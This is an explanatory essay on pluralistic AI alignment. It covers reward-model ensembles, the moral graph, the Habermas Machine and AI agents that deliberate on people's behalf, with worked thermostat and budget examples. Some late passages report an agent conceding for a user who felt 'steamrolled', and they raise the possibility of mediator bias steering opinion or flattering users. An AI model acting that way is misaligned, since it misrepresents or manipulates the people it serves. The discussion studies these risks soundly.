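All three targets depend on someone's judgement. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a domestic robot serving a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. One reader asks in the comments whether everyone's values, including small children's, should have equal weight, or whether better-informed people deserve more trust.

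It helps to separate people's interests from their judgements. The toddler's interest in not getting burned matters as much as anyone's, but its opinion of the stove guard doesn't. The teenager is a harder case, because teenagers know a lot about their own lives but may be reckless with them. With the grandparent, the family must also choose between what he wants now and what he said he wanted before he became ill.

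Giving more weight to knowledgeable people makes most sense when there are facts for them to know. A doctor can judge better than most people whether a medicine is safe, but people agree much less about who is an expert on whether to lie to a widow. Expertise can also come from experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might have answers checked for harm by the annotators whom the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will train the system to miss it too. In other cases, the researchers would consider giving a veto to some people, such as copyright holders whose work a chatbot might copy.

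Developers often choose annotators from a much narrower group than the people their systems affect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that annotators' preferences may determine how a system treats people quite unlike them, especially when a company uses one model in many countries. It also says that "society" may include animals and future generations. Neither can rate a chatbot's answers, so people today would have to judge on their behalf for their interests to count.

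## Ways to act without a single combined preference

A chatbot that must give everyone the same answer has to take a side or find a compromise when people disagree. Chatbots can often avoid this by describing several views, adopting the view a user asks for, or varying their answers as people's views vary. Value pluralists have reason to like these approaches because they don't combine conflicting values. But these approaches don't help much when everyone has to live with one decision, so other methods have the group work on its differences first.

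### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. The table applies them to whether a care robot should tell a comforting lie to a widow with dementia, a question on which people split 60 to 40.

| Kind | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains the case for the lie and the case for the truth |
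| Steerable | Answers from a chosen viewpoint | Answers as someone who never lies would, if the user asks for that |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Recommends the lie in 60% of conversations and the truth in 40% |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. If the threshold for support is too low, the chatbot may present a fringe theory as the equal of a well-supported one, though stating how much support each answer has would help. If the threshold is too high, the chatbot will leave out the views of small minorities.

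*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steerable pluralism includes personalisation. The developer has to decide which viewpoints to allow. A chatbot that tries to answer "as a Catholic would" may also produce a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey. It is a strange way to give advice, because a harmful opinion that 10% of people hold would appear in 10% of answers. The developer must also choose which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world.

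### A small set of reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward models instead of the usual one. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, which means that for every pair of answers, the models that score the first answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it.

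Take the earlier group in which 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Two reward models with these rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce every split exactly. No single ranking can. The best one, A, B, C, is wrong by 40 percentage points on A against B and on A against C. If we square the errors and average them over the three pairs, we get

(0.4² + 0.4² + 0²)/3 = 0.107.

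A small set of reward models can closely match how a million annotators split on each pair, although an exact match might take a huge number. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and build a reward model for each. If a fraction p of all annotators prefer one option in a pair, the expected squared error in the set's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So for a population of any size, some set of 25 reward models has an average squared error of at most 0.01 across pairs, or a typical gap of about ten percentage points.

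Finding a perfect set is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always do it, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). They build an approximate one step by step:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each answer, instead of just the majority's choice.
2. For each pair of answers, subtract the set's current prediction from the actual share.
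3. Train another reward model to fit the remaining error, leaving the earlier ones unchanged.
4. Choose new weights for the whole set, then repeat from step 2.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on new prompts, and adding more than about six helped little. The comparison somewhat favors the method because it assumes that a single reward model always picks the majority's preference outright. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages, so it might also beat the best single ranking.

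Because the method doesn't use records of who gave which judgement, its reward models may not resemble any real people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. A set of reward models with half its weight on the ranking B, A, C and half on C, A, B would also split every pair evenly, but B would be the top answer half the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this would require richer feedback, such as rankings.

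They also worry that the set might contain an extreme reward model. They prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population much more often than the best single model does, without losing too much accuracy. The guarantee is weak for a deeply divided group. If even the best single model disagrees with a random annotator 30% of the time, a model that disagrees three times as often does so 90% of the time, and the theorem allows such models up to half of the total weight.

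Once the set of reward models is ready, the developer can train a separate chatbot on each one. The system can then show users all the chatbots' answers, let each user pick a chatbot, or choose one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism.

### One thermostat for everyone

The five flatmates still have to choose a temperature. Their preferred settings, corrected for the misread dial and the copying, were 20, 23, 17, 20 and 17°C. An Overton answer would list 17, 20 and 23°C with the reasons for each, but the thermostat setting would not change. A steerable system would follow the most recent instruction from any flatmate.

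A distributional system would follow a different flatmate at random each evening, which is the random dictatorship of an earlier section. To see the cost, add up how far each flatmate is from their preferred setting. The total is 12 degrees if the room is at 17°C, 9 at 20°C and 18 at 23°C. The random system would choose these settings on 40%, 40% and 20% of evenings, so the average total is

0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 18 = 12 degrees,

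compared with 9 if the room were always at 20°C. In return, the flatmate who needs 23°C gets it one evening in five instead of never. Some groups would think that fair over a whole winter. It wouldn't work for a boiler, which they buy once. A maximal lottery would choose 20°C every time, because that setting beats every alternative.

Using a set of reward models doesn't avoid the problem either. If the models produce different recommended temperatures, someone has to choose a rule for combining them.

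### The moral graph

A group that needs one decision can try to reduce its disagreement before anyone votes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from the idea that people who support opposing slogans may have values that fit together. They count something as a value only if a person pays attention to it when choosing and cares about it for its own sake. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend may want one that is open and feels intimate, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

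Their process builds a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks a participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when they acted on it.
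2. The chatbot turns the replies into a *values card*, a short list of what the person pays attention to. The participant can edit the card until they are satisfied.
3. A language model names the contexts that each message raises, such as "When advising someone in distress", and the researchers merge duplicate cards.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one.
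5. If most participants say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then ranks the values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D.

In the thermostat example, the interviews might show that one flatmate hates waste and another can't work with cold hands. Both might agree that heating people is wiser than heating rooms, and buy an electric blanket. If they can't afford one, they still have to choose a temperature.

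Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Only one small group of arrows formed a loop, and the researchers ignored it. In the abortion case, they looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly if the researchers simply counted votes. This suggests that the graph can pick up relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, although this is only one example.

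At the end, 89% of participants agreed that their own value's position was fair. They had seen it beside two neighbouring values, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and seeing the less wise one may have made them more likely to agree. They didn't assess the whole graph. They also didn't assess a chatbot that followed the graph, because the researchers hadn't yet trained one, and a person who accepted their value's position could still object to how a chatbot used it.

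Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to the storytelling. Showing other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction would help to check this. Each arrow also received few votes. With three stories per person, 500 people give at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 per arrow.

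Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about who wins and who loses, and that finding a wiser value will not resolve them. For these conflicts, they suggest personalised models or a vote.

### The Habermas Machine

A group can also look for a statement that all its members could endorse. The *Habermas Machine*, an AI system from Google DeepMind, writes such statements. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the system with 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of five.

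1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model writes 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predictions. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
3. The group ranks the four statements, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. Each person privately criticises that statement. The system writes revised versions, and the group votes again.

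To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups, gave one member of each some training as a mediator, and promised them a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view.

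The discussions also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a split of three to two scores 20 points and four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. In other groups, members read each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

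A virtual citizens' assembly followed, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of its nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes a continuing disagreement fairly. That is a good answer, but it means that endorsement may not settle a decision. All five flatmates could endorse "Some of us need more warmth, and others worry about waste" and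 be no closer to choosing a temperature. A developer who wants to understand a disagreement could ask the machine to highlight it instead of seeking consensus, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) suggests.

The machine doesn't check facts either. If everyone in the group believes something false, the statement may repeat it.

### AI representatives

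Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on human attention as the main limit on such systems. One remedy is to give each person an AI agent that takes part for them.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026). At first they had agents representing simulated people write policies in ordinary language. The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable losers, in which the group divided a budget between four priorities. When the topic was AI and privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

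They then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics:

- In *direct discussion*, the person debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- With a *pluralistic agent*, an AI agent interviewed the person and then debated for them.
- With a *single AI*, one AI system interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone, using four invented interviews to represent other people.

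Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers' main result is that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from one of three measures of satisfaction. Doing the same division for the other two gives less impressive figures:

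| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction in a final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standardised units. "Direct" participation meant joining a discussion in which everyone else was an AI agent, so the study can't show how well the agents preserve the value of talking to other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

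Satisfaction may not be the best test. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation, since people may like a system that flatters them or avoids conflict. People also had more chance to reconsider when they took part directly. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them.

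### Whose agent gets its way

Anthis and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, randomly varying the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the match is 100 − 20 = 80.

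Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later, and their influence depended on which language model was used. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference. Exaggerating was less effective than stating the real numbers.

The result about cooperation is more worrying. In the study with real people, those whose agents were less cooperative were also keener on having an agent. Users may therefore learn to ask for stubborn agents, which would put anyone who keeps the default settings at a disadvantage. Four-fifths of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. An organiser can limit message length and randomise who speaks last, but stubbornness is harder to control because an agent that refuses to compromise may be accurately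 representing someone who cares a great deal.

The Habermas Machine combines people's rankings, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that adds up the strength of people's preferences would reward those who overstate them. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that people can still sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, and they can also write more extreme opinions than they hold. The moral graph asks about personal experience, which may be harder to fake than a slogan, but Klingefjord and colleagues tested it only with participants they assumed were sincere.

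Whoever controls the AI system could have more influence than any participant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a mediator's small bias grows as people keep exchanging opinions through it. Tessler and colleagues looked for such an effect in the citizens' assembly and found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved. This finding is somewhat reassuring about their version of the machine, but not about one whose owner wants a particular result.

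### What a minority can count on

A set of reward models gives weight to a minority in proportion to its votes. Methods that produce a shared result make this weight less certain. In the moral graph, for example, an arrow needs majority support, so a value held by a small group can rise only if people outside the group find it wise.

On average, the Habermas Machine gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of group members, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that a good average doesn't guarantee protection for any particular minority. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can choose a statement that only a slight majority prefers. Suppose the language model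 writes 99 neutral statements that everyone finds interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The method will choose the insulting statement if a slight majority prefers it to the others.

Chooi and colleagues propose a rule called the *proportional veto core*, which gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. Under this rule, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example, 2% of the people could block the insult, because they prefer 99% of the alternatives to it, which is more than the required 98%. If people take turns, each striking out an equal share of the statements, at least one statement always survives.

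This protection depends on which statements the language model writes. If 80 of the 100 statements insulted the minority, a minority of 30% could not block them all, because it would prefer only the other 20 statements to every insult. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

Minority views can also disappear before any vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked several language models to summarise them. Every model covered opinions less well when they came from people who saw themselves as a minority.

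Other people never enter the process. The studies of the moral graph and of AI representatives both recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that such studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that nobody is sure how this affects who signs up. A sample can match the population in age and politics and still leave out people who wouldn't work for that pay.

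### Better reasons or pressure

People may converge because they have heard a good argument or because they feel pressure to conform. The Habermas Machine removes some sources of that pressure, since people write in private and never face one another. Without a mediator, reading other people's opinions had no effect on agreement, so learning what others thought doesn't alone explain the change.

But the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26%. This could be because majorities tend to have better arguments, or because a text labelled "group statement" makes dissenters feel outnumbered. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some people the same text labelled as the work of a single stranger. If opinions moved just as much, the "group statement" label would not be the cause.

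In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI system before joining a group discussion. Their opinions changed by an average of 0.73 points over the whole process, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in two other conditions, so the AI-guided reflection doesn't seem to have made people change their opinions more than they otherwise would have.

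The moral graph is harder to judge, because the stories that give people reasons also persuade them. AI representatives raise a different problem, since an agent can agree to a compromise for someone who hasn't changed their mind. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

Asking people again later, in private, would be a useful check on all these methods. If the flatmate who wanted 23°C still accepts 20°C a month later and can explain why, the discussion probably gave them a reason. It probably didn't if they have secretly bought a fan heater.
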